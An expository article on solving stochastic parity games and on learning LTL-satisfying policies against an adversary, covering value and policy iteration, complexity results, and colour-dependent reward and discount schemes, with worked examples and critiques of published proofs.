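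This argument is not quite a proof, because a policy can preserve the value at every step and still lose. Suppose that in some state of colour 0 the agent can either stay or leave for a fair coin flip that decides the game. The value is 1/2, and staying for one more step preserves it, but an agent that stays forever sees only colour 0 and loses. An optimal policy must therefore also make the right colours recur. Chatterjee and Fijalkow (2011), in *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games*, state the known theorem that there is always a memoryless policy that does both.

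The theorem leaves finitely many policies to check. In the charger's product, the agent has a real choice only at the entrance, so it has two deterministic memoryless policies and the adversary has four. Comparing the eight pairs gives the value of 0.1. This approach is impractical for larger games, because 100 agent states with two actions each allow $2^{100}$ policies, about $10^{30}$.

Policy iteration starts from any agent policy. Fixing this policy turns the game into an MDP for the adversary, and solving that MDP gives the adversary's best response. The algorithm then improves the agent's policy against this response and repeats until it can't improve the policy further. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) reports that all existing algorithms for computing the value of these games worked this way, and that one of them spent a significant part of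 its running time solving these MDPs.

### The almost-sure winning region

Many methods begin by finding the almost-sure winning region, the set of states from which the agent can win with probability one. For the task "visit a goal again and again and never enter an unsafe state", Niu and Clark, in *Secure Control Under Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, an earlier conference paper, find this region by elimination:

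- Discard the unsafe states, every agent action that could lead to a discarded state under some adversary action, and every state where the agent has no actions left.
- Discard every state from which the adversary can rule out any chance of reaching a goal state.
- Repeat until nothing changes.

In each remaining state, the agent plays every remaining action with positive probability. The run then never leaves the region, and from every state it reaches a goal within $n$ steps with probability at least $p > 0$, where $n$ is the number of states. The probability of reaching no goal in $kn$ steps is therefore at most $(1-p)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. Since this holds from every state, the agent almost surely reaches goals infinitely often.

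Parity conditions with more colours need a more elaborate procedure. In *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*, Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026) use a known reduction to replace each random move with a small gadget of player moves, then run an existing solver on the resulting game, which has no random moves. In the charger's product, the region consists of the two "Stuck" states.

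### Value iteration

Value iteration computes the best worst-case chance of reaching a target set. It gives each target state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, and then updates all the other states repeatedly:

$$v_{k+1}(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_k(s') & \text{if the agent moves in } s,\\ \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_k(s') & \text{if the adversary moves in } s.\end{cases}$$

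After $k$ updates, $v_k(s)$ is the best worst-case chance of reaching the target within $k$ steps, so the values rise towards the true answer. In the charger's game, with "Stuck" as the target, the first update gives the entrance a value of 0.1 through "go up", and later updates don't change it.

Knowing when to stop is harder. Suppose a state leads to the target with probability 0.0001, to a dead end with probability 0.0001, and otherwise back to itself. The true value is 1/2, but the first update raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.0001. A program that stops when its estimates change by less than 0.001 would report 0.0001.

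Bounded value iteration avoids this by running a second sequence that starts from 1 and falls. The true value lies between the two, so the program can stop when they are close. In this example, each update multiplies the gap by 0.9998, so it takes about 34,500 updates to bring it below 0.001. The method works only if the two sequences have the same limit, which loops can prevent.

### A loop that breaks the MDP recipe

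In an MDP, the states that a run visits infinitely often form, with probability one, an end component, which is a set of states where the agent can stay forever and keep visiting every state. If the largest colour in an end component is odd, the agent can win from anywhere inside it with probability one. The designer therefore only has to find these winning components and maximise the chance of reaching one.

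The obvious extension to games, maximising the worst-case chance of reaching the almost-sure winning region, fails even in a game with three states. In the state "Loop", which has colour 1, the adversary can stay or leave. If it leaves, the run moves with equal probability to "Won", where colour 1 repeats forever, or "Lost", where colour 0 repeats forever.

An adversary that stays in "Loop" forever loses, because colour 1 recurs. Its best policy is to leave, so the value is 1/2. The almost-sure winning region contains only "Won", since the adversary can reach "Lost" from "Loop" with probability 1/2. The worst-case chance of reaching "Won" is 0, because the adversary can stay in "Loop", and the recipe counts that run as a failure even though the agent wins it. Counting "Loop" as a good component is also wrong, since the run starts there and the answer becomes 1.

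At "Loop" the update rule is $v = \min(v, 1/2)$, which every number from 0 to 1/2 satisfies. Value iteration from below stays at 0, while iteration from above reaches the correct value, 1/2. In the earlier example, where the agent could stay in colour 0 or leave for the coin flip, the equation is $v = \max(v, 1/2)$. There, iteration from below gives the correct value, while iteration from above stays at 1. In a game that contains both states, neither sequence gives all the right values. Phalakarn and Hasuo identify this as the main obstacle to value iteration for stochastic parity games: the update rule does not depend on the colours, and the true values are in general neither its smallest nor its largest solution.

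Policy iteration handles the loop correctly because it fixes one player's policy before applying the MDP recipe. The adversary then faces an ordinary MDP and maximises its chance of reaching "Lost", and that maximum is 1/2.

Phalakarn and Hasuo repair value iteration by repeatedly computing the almost-sure winning regions of smaller games, which change as the bounds improve. The algorithm uses the fact that a player who plays optimally does not remain where the opponent wins. The adversary would lose by staying in "Loop", so it has to leave, and the lower bound can rise from 0 to 1/2, the value of the exit. Phalakarn and Hasuo prove that the method converges and describe it as the first bounded value iteration for these games.

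Baier and colleagues use a different split to build certificates for whole families of policies. If the run stays in some region with probability at least $\lambda$, and almost surely either meets the parity condition or leaves the region, the agent wins with probability at least $\lambda$. For the loop, the region is "Loop" together with "Won". The run leaves this region with probability at most 1/2 and has only colour 1 while inside it, so the agent wins with probability at least 1/2.

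Another method turns the colours into small chances of ending the game. Chatterjee and Fijalkow's construction for parity games without chance gives every move a small probability of stopping the game, in the agent's favour if the colour is good for it and in the adversary's favour otherwise. More important colours get larger stopping probabilities, so they outweigh less important ones. The agent wins the original game exactly when it can win the new one with probability at least 1/2. The construction also works approximately in games with chance, if the stopping probabilities are small enough. If each visit to "Loop" ends the game in the agent's favour with probability 0.01, an adversary that stays forever loses almost surely. Its best choice is to leave at once, which gives the agent a winning probability of $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505$, close to the true value.

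### Why simultaneous moves call for randomisation

When both players act at once, a predictable agent can be at a serious disadvantage. In the game where a robot advances if the two players' picks match, let $v$ be its chance of eventual success after a mismatch. A deterministic pick guarantees only $v$, while a fair coin guarantees $(1+v)/2$. Value iteration from 0 therefore gives 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on towards 1 with coin tosses, but stays at 0 with deterministic picks.

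Each update now requires the solution of a small matrix game, in which the agent chooses probabilities for its actions and the adversary responds. A linear program can solve this. But the final value may not be a fraction, even if all the transition probabilities are. Suppose that the agent wins if both players pick A and loses if they pick differently. If both pick B, a fair coin decides whether the agent wins or the round starts again. Solving the matrix game gives

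$$v = \frac{1+v}{3+v}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.414,$$

and the agent's best policy is to pick A with this same probability.

### Niu and Clark's attacker

In Niu and Clark's model, the attacker can observe the agent for as long as it likes and learn the agent's policy, including the action probabilities, before choosing a policy of its own. It can't see which action the agent has randomly drawn for the current step. The paper restricts both players to memoryless policies on the product game.

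Its optimality condition says that the value of a state is what the agent can secure by mixing its actions now, if later states have their own values:

$$v(s) = \max_{\mu} \min_{\tau} \sum_{a,b,s'} \mu(a \mid s)\,\tau(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,v(s').$$

The algorithm builds the product of the game and a Rabin automaton and looks for accepting components that the agent can keep the run inside. It then uses value iteration to compute the probability of reaching one.

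The case study is a delivery drone on a grid with 400 states. The drone must visit three destinations in order, return home and stay there forever, without ever hitting an obstacle. From eight starting points, the computed policy satisfies the formula with worst-case probabilities between 0.49 and 0.90. For a policy computed as if there were no attacker, the range is 0.17 to 0.61. Niu and Clark report an average improvement of about 91%, which is the mean of the eight percentage gains. The average probability rises from 0.37 to 0.65.

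The product has 2,000 states and 41,700 transitions. On a laptop, computing the policy took 45 seconds and building the product took 80, but estimating the transition probabilities by simulation took 890. (The paper also treats a drone that has to break a safety rule as rarely as possible.)

The method gives the wrong answer for the loop. Niu and Clark claim that, for every memoryless agent policy, the worst-case probability of satisfying the formula equals the worst-case probability of reaching an accepting component. In the loop these probabilities are 1/2 and 0. Their proof wrongly assumes that the adversary policy that minimizes the probability of reaching an accepting component also minimizes the probability of satisfying the formula. In the loop, "stay" minimizes the probability of reaching one, but the adversary has to choose "leave" to minimize the probability of satisfaction. They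 also claim that the optimality condition has only one solution, but assigning the same number to every state always solves it, and the loop has many solutions even when "Won" is fixed at 1 and "Lost" at 0. The conference paper states the same reduction for its narrower class of formulas.

If the agent does win almost surely in the components, this error can only make the guarantee too low. The drone's task could contain such a loop, for example if the attacker can choose whether to dislodge a drone already parked at home.

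The definition of a component may cause an error in the opposite direction. It requires the states to be strongly connected, meaning that a path leads from each state to every other. If moves that only the adversary can choose count as connections, the adversary might keep the game forever in a non-accepting state of an "accepting" component. The reported guarantee would then be 1 when the true one is 0. The elimination procedure in the conference paper avoids this error by requiring a chance of reaching the goal whatever the adversary does.

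The restriction to memoryless policies matters too. In the wait-or-act game it lowers the value from 1 to 0.

Both papers also propose updating a state only if its value would grow by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, which limits the number of updates. Niu and Clark claim in the conference version that the result is then within this factor of the limit. But for the slow state above, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the updates stop at about 0.01, while the limit is 0.5. The conference version's claim of a polynomial-time algorithm therefore needs caution. Its operation count, $O(|S|^2 |U_C||U_A|)$ for $|S|$ states and $|U_C|$ and $|U_A|$ actions for the two players, fits a single round of updates better than a full computation.

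### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether the value of a turn-based parity game is at least 0.9 is in both NP and coNP, which means that a computer can quickly check a proof of either answer. If the answer is yes, an optimal memoryless policy for the agent proves it, because one can fix that policy and solve the adversary's MDP in polynomial time to check the result. If the answer is no, an adversary policy proves it in the same way. Problems in both classes are unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, but membership in both doesn't provide a fast algorithm.

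| Game | What is known, in terms of the product's size |
|---|---|
| MDP, parity condition | polynomial time |
| Turn-based without chance, parity condition | quasipolynomial time |
| Turn-based without chance, Rabin condition | NP-complete |
| Turn-based with chance, parity condition | in NP and coNP; quasipolynomial time since October 2026 |
| Simultaneous moves with chance, parity condition | short, quickly checkable proofs for approximate values |

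The Rabin entry follows from *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026), which lists the adversary's side of the problem as coNP-complete. Niu and Clark's search for accepting components runs in polynomial time, so unless P = NP, it can't find the exact winning region of every Rabin product against adversaries with memory.

Soleymani and Farina (2026) give the new result for turn-based games with chance in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*. Quasipolynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Their method first uses known reductions to turn the game into a discounted one, where each update multiplies the distance between any two lists of values by at most $1-\gamma$. Ordinary value iteration needs roughly $1/\gamma$ updates for each fixed gain in accuracy, which can be exponentially many because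 $\gamma$ can be exponentially small.

Their algorithm instead keeps a box that contains the true values and cuts every side to 7/8 of its length in each round, so 104 rounds shrink the sides from 1 to less than a millionth. Deciding which end of each side to cut is the hard part. The algorithm does this by solving problems with half as many coordinates, which give weakly informative answers, and taking a majority vote over many of these answers. For $d$ coordinates and accuracy $\varepsilon$, the total work is at most $(\log \tfrac{1}{\gamma\varepsilon})^{C \log^2 d}$ for some constant $C$.

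In the same month, OpenAI published AI-generated quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games (catalogued in *OpenAI Math*, 2026). Soleymani and Farina explain that those algorithms exploit the structure of the games, whereas their own works for any update rule that never moves two points further apart.

It is still unknown whether games with chance can be solved in polynomial time. In *Attractors Is All You Need*, van der Heijden (2025) claims a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games without chance, but Soleymani and Farina, writing eleven months later, mention only quasipolynomial ones. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts describes an AI-generated algorithm for linear programming, but it does not settle the question either. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers have, but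 a known translation of parity games into linear programs can produce numbers with exponentially many digits, so each step may itself be slow.

*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) shows that approximating the value of a parity game with simultaneous moves is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The previous bound also required an oracle for NP problems.

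### What software can do

Software for solving these games lags behind the theory. In a September 2026 survey, Baier and colleagues report that PRISM-games, a model checker for stochastic games, supports safety and reachability but not parity conditions or full LTL. Mungojerrie can solve stochastic parity games, but it uses reinforcement learning and guarantees an optimal policy only in the limit. Storm, another model checker, can read stochastic games but not solve them, and an older tool called GIST no longer seems to be available. Baier and colleagues built a proof of concept by combining several of these programs with a solver for games without chance.

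Computing the almost-sure winning region separately and giving PRISM-games the remaining reachability problem can produce the wrong value. For the three-state loop, it would return 0. Adding small stopping probabilities to the game first would give a reachability problem with nearly the right value, but in larger games these probabilities may have to be so small that value iteration becomes very slow.

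## Learning with rewards derived from the formula

Value iteration and policy iteration need every transition probability in the game, and estimating these can take longer than solving the game, as it did for Niu and Clark's drone. A model-free learner neither estimates nor stores them, and improves its policy only from the states it visits and the rewards it receives. It still needs the automaton and the labelling, because it has to update the automaton's state after each step to determine which colour has just occurred.

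Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of discounted rewards, so the designer has to turn colours into rewards. If every odd colour gives a reward of 1 and every even colour gives 0, with the same discount factor everywhere, then a run that alternates between colours 1 and 0 receives the same total reward as a run that alternates between 1 and 2, although the first satisfies the formula and the second violates it.

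### Rewards and discounts that depend on the colour

Bozkurt and colleagues make the discount factor depend on the colour as well. If there are $K$ colours, numbered from 0 to $K-1$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, a product state of colour $C$ has

$$R = \begin{cases} \varepsilon^{K-C} & \text{if } C \text{ is odd},\\ 0 & \text{if } C \text{ is even,}\end{cases} \qquad \gamma = 1 - \varepsilon^{K-C}.$$

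The return $G_t$ from step $t$ onward is the reward at that step plus the discounted return from the next step:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \varepsilon^{K-C} + (1-\varepsilon^{K-C})\,G_{t+1} & \text{if } C \text{ is odd},\\ (1-\varepsilon^{K-C})\,G_{t+1} & \text{if } C \text{ is even.}\end{cases}$$

So an odd colour pulls the return towards 1 and an even colour pulls it towards 0, and the return always stays between the two. Larger colours pull harder, by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ for each step up in colour. With three colours and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the numbers are:

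| Colour | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.999999 |

A run that alternates between colours 1 and 0, starting with 1, has the return

$$\frac{0.0001}{1 - 0.9999 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.99.$$

For a run that alternates between 1 and 2, the factor 0.99 replaces 0.999999, and the return drops to about 0.01. The true satisfaction probabilities are 1 and 0.

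The scheme also gives the right answer for the charging robot, whose automaton has three colours. Once the robot is on and at the charger, the adversary can force the colours 1, 2, 1, 2, which give a return of about 0.01. "Go down" always leads there, so its return is also about 0.01. "Go up" gets the robot stuck at the charger with probability 0.1, where colour 1 repeats forever and the return approaches 1. The total return of "go up" is about 0.107, so an agent that maximises the return chooses it. This return slightly overestimates the true worst-case probability of 0.1, so it can't serve as a guarantee by itself.

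### Why the return approaches the satisfaction probability

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that for any fixed pair of deterministic memoryless policies in the product, the expected return tends to the satisfaction probability as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0. With both policies fixed, the run almost surely enters a closed set of states that it visits forever, and the largest colour in that set determines whether the formula holds.

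Take a closed set whose largest colour $k$ is odd, and write $r = \varepsilon^{K-k}$ for the pull of that colour. Pick one state with colour $k$, and let $n$ be the expected number of steps between visits to it. In the worst case, all the other states have the even colour $k-1$, each with a pull of $\varepsilon r$ towards 0. Between two visits these add up to at most about $n\varepsilon r$, against a pull of $r$ towards 1 at the visit itself. This gives the bound

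$$v \ge \frac{1}{1 + n\varepsilon(1-r)},$$

which tends to 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. (The published proof has a minus sign in the denominator, which would make this lower bound larger than 1. The conclusion still holds with the correct sign.) If the largest colour is even, the same reasoning shows that the return is at most $n\varepsilon$, which tends to 0.

As $\varepsilon$ tends to 0, the steps before the run enters a closed set have less and less effect on the return. If there are $m$ such steps on average, they change the return by at most about $m\varepsilon$, because no colour changes it by more than $\varepsilon$ in one step. In the limit, the return equals the probability of entering a closed set whose largest colour is odd, which is the satisfaction probability.

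A small enough positive $\varepsilon$ gives the right policy, but $\varepsilon$ can't be 0 because every reward would vanish. A finite product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so they can produce only finitely many satisfaction probabilities, and any two different ones are at least some distance $d$ apart. Once $\varepsilon$ is so small that every return is within $d/2$ of the corresponding probability, a policy that is suboptimal for the formula can't have the best worst-case return. In his thesis, Bozkurt compares this to Blackwell optimality, where one policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. The argument requires both players to have deterministic memoryless optimal policies, so it covers turn-based games but not games with simultaneous moves.

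### Minimax-Q step by step

Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994, learns the best worst-case return from experience. It keeps a table with a number $Q(s,a)$ for every product state $s$ and action $a$, an estimate of the return after taking $a$ in $s$ if both players then play optimally. During training, the program picks actions for both players. With some probability it tries a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the largest table entry if the agent moves and the smallest if the adversary moves. It then observes the next state $s'$ and updates the entry with a learning rate $\alpha$:

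$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R(s) + \gamma(s)\, V(s')\right].$$

Here $V(s')$ is the largest entry for $s'$ if the agent moves there and the smallest if the adversary does.

For example, suppose the robot's current estimate for "go up" is 0.08 and $\alpha = 0.1$. It tries the action and gets stuck at the charger, where its only action has an estimate of 0.5. The entrance has colour 2, so the reward is 0 and the discount factor is 0.99. The new estimate is $0.9 \times 0.08 + 0.1 \times 0.99 \times 0.5 \approx 0.12$. If the robot instead reaches the charger without getting stuck, the adversary moves next. If the estimates are 0.02 for "turn off" and 0.6 for "move", the update uses 0.02, and the estimate for "go up" falls to about 0.074. The adversary's good replies therefore lower the robot's estimates even when the adversary doesn't play them.

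According to *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, the table converges to the optimal returns for the chosen $\varepsilon$ if the players try every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The players can otherwise follow almost any policies during learning. The result applies to infinitely long training and gives no number of samples that would be enough.

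Convergence can be very slow. In the stuck state where colour 1 repeats forever, the correct entry is 1 and the reward is 0.0001. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each update closes one hundred-thousandth of the remaining gap, so an entry that starts at 0 needs about 69,000 updates to reach one half. More colours make this worse. With seven colours and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the discount factor for colour 0 is $1 - 10^{-14}$. Neural networks often use single-precision numbers, and in single precision even $1 - 10^{-8}$ rounds to 1.

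### How a fixed ε can favour the wrong policy

A larger $\varepsilon$ speeds up learning, but it can change which policy looks best. For example, a robot might have a choice between two routes, with three colours and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ as before. The safe route is a loop of 100 steps that satisfies the formula on every run, with colour 1 on one step and colour 0 on the other 99. The risky route leads with probability 0.6 to a short loop that alternates between colours 1 and 0, and with probability 0.4 to a dead end where the colour is always 0.

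On the safe route, the single step with colour 1 moves the return towards 1 with a weight of 0.0001, and the other steps together move it towards 0 with a weight of 0.000099. These weights are nearly equal, so the return is about 0.50. The risky route has a higher return of $0.6 \times 0.99 \approx 0.59$. A learner that has converged perfectly will therefore choose the risky route and violate the formula on 40% of its runs, although the safe route would satisfy it on all of them.

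This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that some small enough $\varepsilon$ exists. In this game the safe route scores higher if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0068. If the safe loop takes 10,000 steps instead of 100, $\varepsilon$ has to be below about 0.00007. The threshold also falls if the competing policies are closer in probability. A designer who doesn't know the game doesn't know the loop lengths or the size of these gaps, and can't tell from a converged learning curve that $\varepsilon$ was too large.

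Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, derive explicit safe values for a closely related construction, in which each colour ends the game with a small probability. Their formula uses only the number of states $n$, the smallest transition probability $\delta$ and the largest denominator $M$ among the transition probabilities. The most important colour may end the game with a probability of at most

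$$\frac{\delta^{\,n}}{8\,(n!)^2 M^{2n^2}},$$

and each less important colour needs a probability smaller by a similar factor. A designer who had bounds on these three numbers could therefore choose safe values without knowing the rest of the game.

The values are far too small for learning, though. This model counts the two random moves separately, so the charger's product has 11 states, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $M = 10$. The formula then caps the largest probability at about $10^{-269}$, although $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is small enough to give the right policy. Berthon and colleagues say their reduction is unlikely to be very efficient in practice. They wrote it for solving known games, where it lets any solver for reachability games handle parity conditions.

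### Ending the game at random

Hahn and colleagues had earlier used random endings for learning. As in Chatterjee and Fijalkow's construction, any move may end the game, and the player whom the move's colour favours then wins. Hahn and colleagues end the game with probability $\varepsilon^{K-C}$ after a move of colour $C$, and give the agent an undiscounted reward of 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise.

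The expected return in this game satisfies the same equation as in the scheme with colour-dependent discounts. An odd colour contributes 1 with probability $\varepsilon^{K-C}$ and the future return otherwise, while an even colour contributes 0 or the future return. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on the expected return as a 1% chance that the game stops. Both schemes therefore rank policies identically, and with a fixed $\varepsilon$ both can rank them wrongly.

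Colour-dependent discounts and random endings give the learner the same reward on average, but in different forms. In a three-colour game, the discounts give a reward of 0.0001 on every visit to colour 1, while random endings give a reward of 1 on an average of one visit in 10,000 and nothing on the rest. Random endings therefore produce a much noisier signal, and as the number of colours grows, the learner may never see a reward at all.

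Hahn and colleagues tested their method on 14 games with between 6 and 99,241 states, tuning $\varepsilon$ and the other settings for each one. After training, they fixed the agent's policy and computed its worst-case satisfaction probability with a model checker. The average over three runs matched the optimal value in 12 of the games. In a variant of cops and robbers, it was 0.86 instead of 0.867. In a grid world with two robots and 45,784 states, it was 0.94 instead of 1, although the learner's estimate was 1. That game took 1,031 seconds of training, while the others took less than 14 seconds each. Twelve of the 14 games have two colours and the other two have three, so these results provide little evidence about formulas that need many colours.

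For MDPs, the same paper gives a faster method that needs only the first power of $\varepsilon$. A small random gadget, the priority tracker, runs alongside the product and at some point selects a pair of colours to monitor, say 2 and 3. It later moves up if a larger colour appears. If colour 3 keeps recurring while the tracker is monitoring this pair, the agent eventually wins. On an MDP with six colours, the tracker cut the training time from 58 to 14 seconds.

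An adversary that sees the tracker can defeat it. In the paper's counterexample, the adversary makes all the moves, and in each round it can take a loop with colour 1 or a detour with colours 3 and 2. The largest recurring colour is 1 or 3 whatever it does, so the agent always wins the original game. But the adversary can take detours until the tracker starts watching 2 and 3, and then take the loop with colour 1 forever. The tracker then needs another colour 3, which never appears, so the agent loses the game with the tracker. Limit-deterministic automata fail against adversaries for the same reason.

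### One Rabin pair, or several

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives*, which presents an earlier scheme by Bozkurt's group, starts from a Rabin automaton with one pair $(B, G)$. A run must visit $G$ infinitely often and $B$ only finitely often. The reward is small in $G$ and zero in all other states. Discounting is steepest in $B$, weaker in $G$, and weakest elsewhere. As the three discount factors approach 1, the discounting in $G$ must become negligible compared with that in $B$, and the discounting outside both sets must become negligible compared with that in $G$.

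This is the three-colour case of the parity scheme, with $B$ as colour 2, $G$ as colour 1 and everything else as colour 0. Bozkurt used the discount factors $1-0.01$, $1-0.01^2$ and $1-0.01^3$ in his experiments, which match the three-colour example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

For a formula with several Rabin pairs, the method makes one copy of the product for each pair and lets the agent jump between copies. Each jump passes through a state that counts as bad, so an agent that jumps forever loses and must eventually settle on one pair. An adversary that sees the current copy can exploit this, so the method guarantees only a lower bound on the value. But the game grows only in proportion to the number of pairs. Bozkurt explains that an exact reduction to a single pair would probably need exponentially many states, since solving stochastic Rabin games is NP-complete.

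In one experiment, a robot on a five-by-five grid had to visit two kinds of cell again and again, settle in one of two types of safe area, and avoid a second robot controlled by the adversary. After 512,000 episodes, the agent's policy depended on where the other robot was. For one position of that robot, the agent switched to the second Rabin pair and stayed in its corner, because the pursuer would risk getting trapped on the way there. Being able to switch pairs helped the agent here, even though the theory only provides a lower bound.

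### Introducing colours only when they are needed

The parity scheme handles any LTL formula, but it gives small colours tiny rewards. In a game with five colours and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a visit to colour 1 earns a reward of only $10^{-8}$. Such rewards are unnecessarily small if larger colours stop appearing once the agent plays well. Bozkurt and colleagues propose lazy colour generation, which stacks up to $K$ copies of the product as levels. Level $j$ uses the rewards and discounts of a game with $j$ colours, and any larger colour counts as $j-1$. On level 2, a visit to colour 1 earns 0.01, a million times more than in the five-colour scheme.

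Play starts on level 1. Whenever the run meets a colour $C$ that is too large for the current level, it moves with probability $\tau$ to level $C+1$, where $C$ is the largest colour. It never moves down. If a large colour keeps recurring, the run almost surely reaches a level that treats it correctly. If the large colour appears only a few times, the run may stay on a low level, which does no harm because only recurring colours count. $\tau$ must shrink more slowly than $\varepsilon$ so that time spent on levels that are too low has a vanishing effect on the return. The experiments used $\tau = \sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.1$.

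This method is also guaranteed to find an optimal policy when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but at a fixed $\varepsilon$ it can rank policies even less accurately than the original scheme. Level 1 gives no rewards and applies a discount factor of 0.99 at every step. On the safe 100-step loop, colour 1 appears once per round, so the run needs about ten rounds, or 1,000 steps, to leave level 1. Discounting removes most of the return by then, so the safe route scores at most 0.07, against about 0.50 for the risky route. For a loop of $n$ steps, the original scheme's error grows roughly with $n\varepsilon$, while this method's error grows with $n\varepsilon/\tau$, or $n\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the chosen $\tau$. Lazy colour generation therefore suits tasks in which the important colours recur quickly.

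A second variant always uses three colours. The agent announces an odd colour $k$ that it aims to keep seeing. From then on, $k$ counts as colour 1, smaller colours count as 0, and larger ones count as 2, even if they are odd. The agent may later switch to a larger odd colour but never to a smaller one. As $\varepsilon$ tends to 0, the return is at most the true satisfaction probability, because a run satisfies the formula if $k$ keeps recurring and larger colours eventually stop. The bound is tight if the agent can reach a part of the game where the adversary can no longer change the largest recurring colour. Elsewhere, the adversary can wait for the announcement and respond to it, as it does with the priority tracker.

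### Three grid worlds

Bozkurt and colleagues compared the methods on three small grids. A robot tries to move to a neighbouring cell, and an adversary that sees its choice can push it sideways with a total probability of up to 0.2. The formula was the same in all three:

$$\big((FG\,\text{workspace} \wedge GF\,\text{charger} \wedge GF\,\text{region}) \vee FG\,\text{charger}\big) \wedge G\,\neg\text{danger}.$$

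The robot must either settle in the workspace and keep visiting both a charger and an assigned region, or settle at a charger. It must never enter the danger zone. The parity automaton for this formula has four states and five colours. All experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.01$, episodes of 1,000 steps and a random action half of the time. The results are averages over ten runs. A model checker computed the worst-case satisfaction probability of the learned policies, so the learning curves account for adversaries other than the one from training.

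| Method | Settle at a charger outside the workspace (colour 3 recurs) | Settle at a charger inside the workspace (colour 1 recurs) | Move between charger and region (colour 3 recurs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five colours at once | learned well | no convergence before $10^8$ steps | converged slowly |
| Lazy colour generation | nearly as good | learned well | best by far |
| Three-colour approximation | nearly as good | slightly better than lazy | failed |
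| Random endings | poor | no convergence in $10^9$ steps | failed |

The rewards explain most of this. In the first grid, the relevant colour is 3, which earns a reward of 0.0001 per visit in the five-colour scheme, so there is little to gain from using fewer colours. In the second grid, it is colour 1, which earns only $10^{-8}$ per visit. With random endings, a robot that spent all $10^9$ steps at the charger would win only about ten times, so a learner that still has to find the charger has almost nothing to learn from.

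The three-colour approximation fails on the third grid. The robot has to keep moving left in three cells, or the adversary can eventually pull it into the danger zone. If the agent announces colour 3, the adversary can drag the robot to a different charging cell, where only colour 1 recurs. If it announces colour 1, the adversary can pull it out of that cell. No single announcement works, although a policy that doesn't commit to either colour satisfies the formula.

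The comparison puts random endings at a disadvantage because it fixes $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, whereas Hahn and colleagues tuned it separately for each game and went as high as 0.1. With five colours, using 0.1 would raise the chance of an ending at colour 1 from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$, but could favour the wrong policy. The experiments do show that random endings scale badly with the number of colours when $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.01.

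### A robot arm with a neural network

A table can't store every position of a robot arm, so for a simulated arm with seven joints, Bozkurt and colleagues combined lazy colour generation with soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and others to estimate their value. The arm had to touch a green and a blue ball repeatedly, eventually stay inside the smallest box containing both, and never touch a red ball. The automaton had three states and three colours.

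The adversary in this experiment moves only once per episode, before the arm starts. It gets five random positions for the red ball and picks the one with the lowest estimated chance of success. The arm then trains for 50 steps. The researchers report reasonable policies after about 0.7 million steps and near-optimal ones after about 1.4 million, averaged over ten runs.

These success rates are not worst-case satisfaction probabilities. No finite test can establish that the arm will touch two balls infinitely often, so a 200-step evaluation run counted as a success if the arm touched both balls at least five times after step 100 and never hit the red one. The stated criterion omits the requirement to stay inside the box. The red ball's position came from the network's value estimates, and a better adversary might have found a position that was harder for the arm. The convergence theorem doesn't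 apply, because it covers learning with tables, and soft actor-critic also adds a bonus for random-looking behaviour to the rewards. The experiment shows that rewards derived from a formula can train a neural network on a continuous task. Bozkurt and colleagues say the sparse rewards from random endings prevent such training.

### Rewards that a simulator can differentiate

Even with better discounts, the reward changes only when the automaton reads a different label. A robot arm that stops just short of a ball earns no more reward than one that stays far away. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, address this for a single agent without an adversary. They use simulators that compute how a small change in an action would change the following states, so the learner can follow the slope of the reward instead of waiting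 to succeed by chance.

For this to work, the labels must change smoothly. Normally a proposition such as "the speed is below the limit" is either true or false, and the automaton jumps from one state to another. The new method assigns the proposition a probability that depends on how far the speed is from the limit. The automaton then has a probability of being in each of its states, and the reward varies smoothly with the robot's actions. This smooth reward only approximates the one derived from the formula, but Bozkurt and colleagues prove a bound on the difference, which the designer can tighten.

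In simulated control tasks with complex contact forces, policies trained much faster with this method than with ordinary labels and achieved up to twice the return. The method uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, so an adversarial version would need a different automaton, such as a deterministic parity automaton, and training against an opponent.

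## What can be guaranteed after finitely many samples

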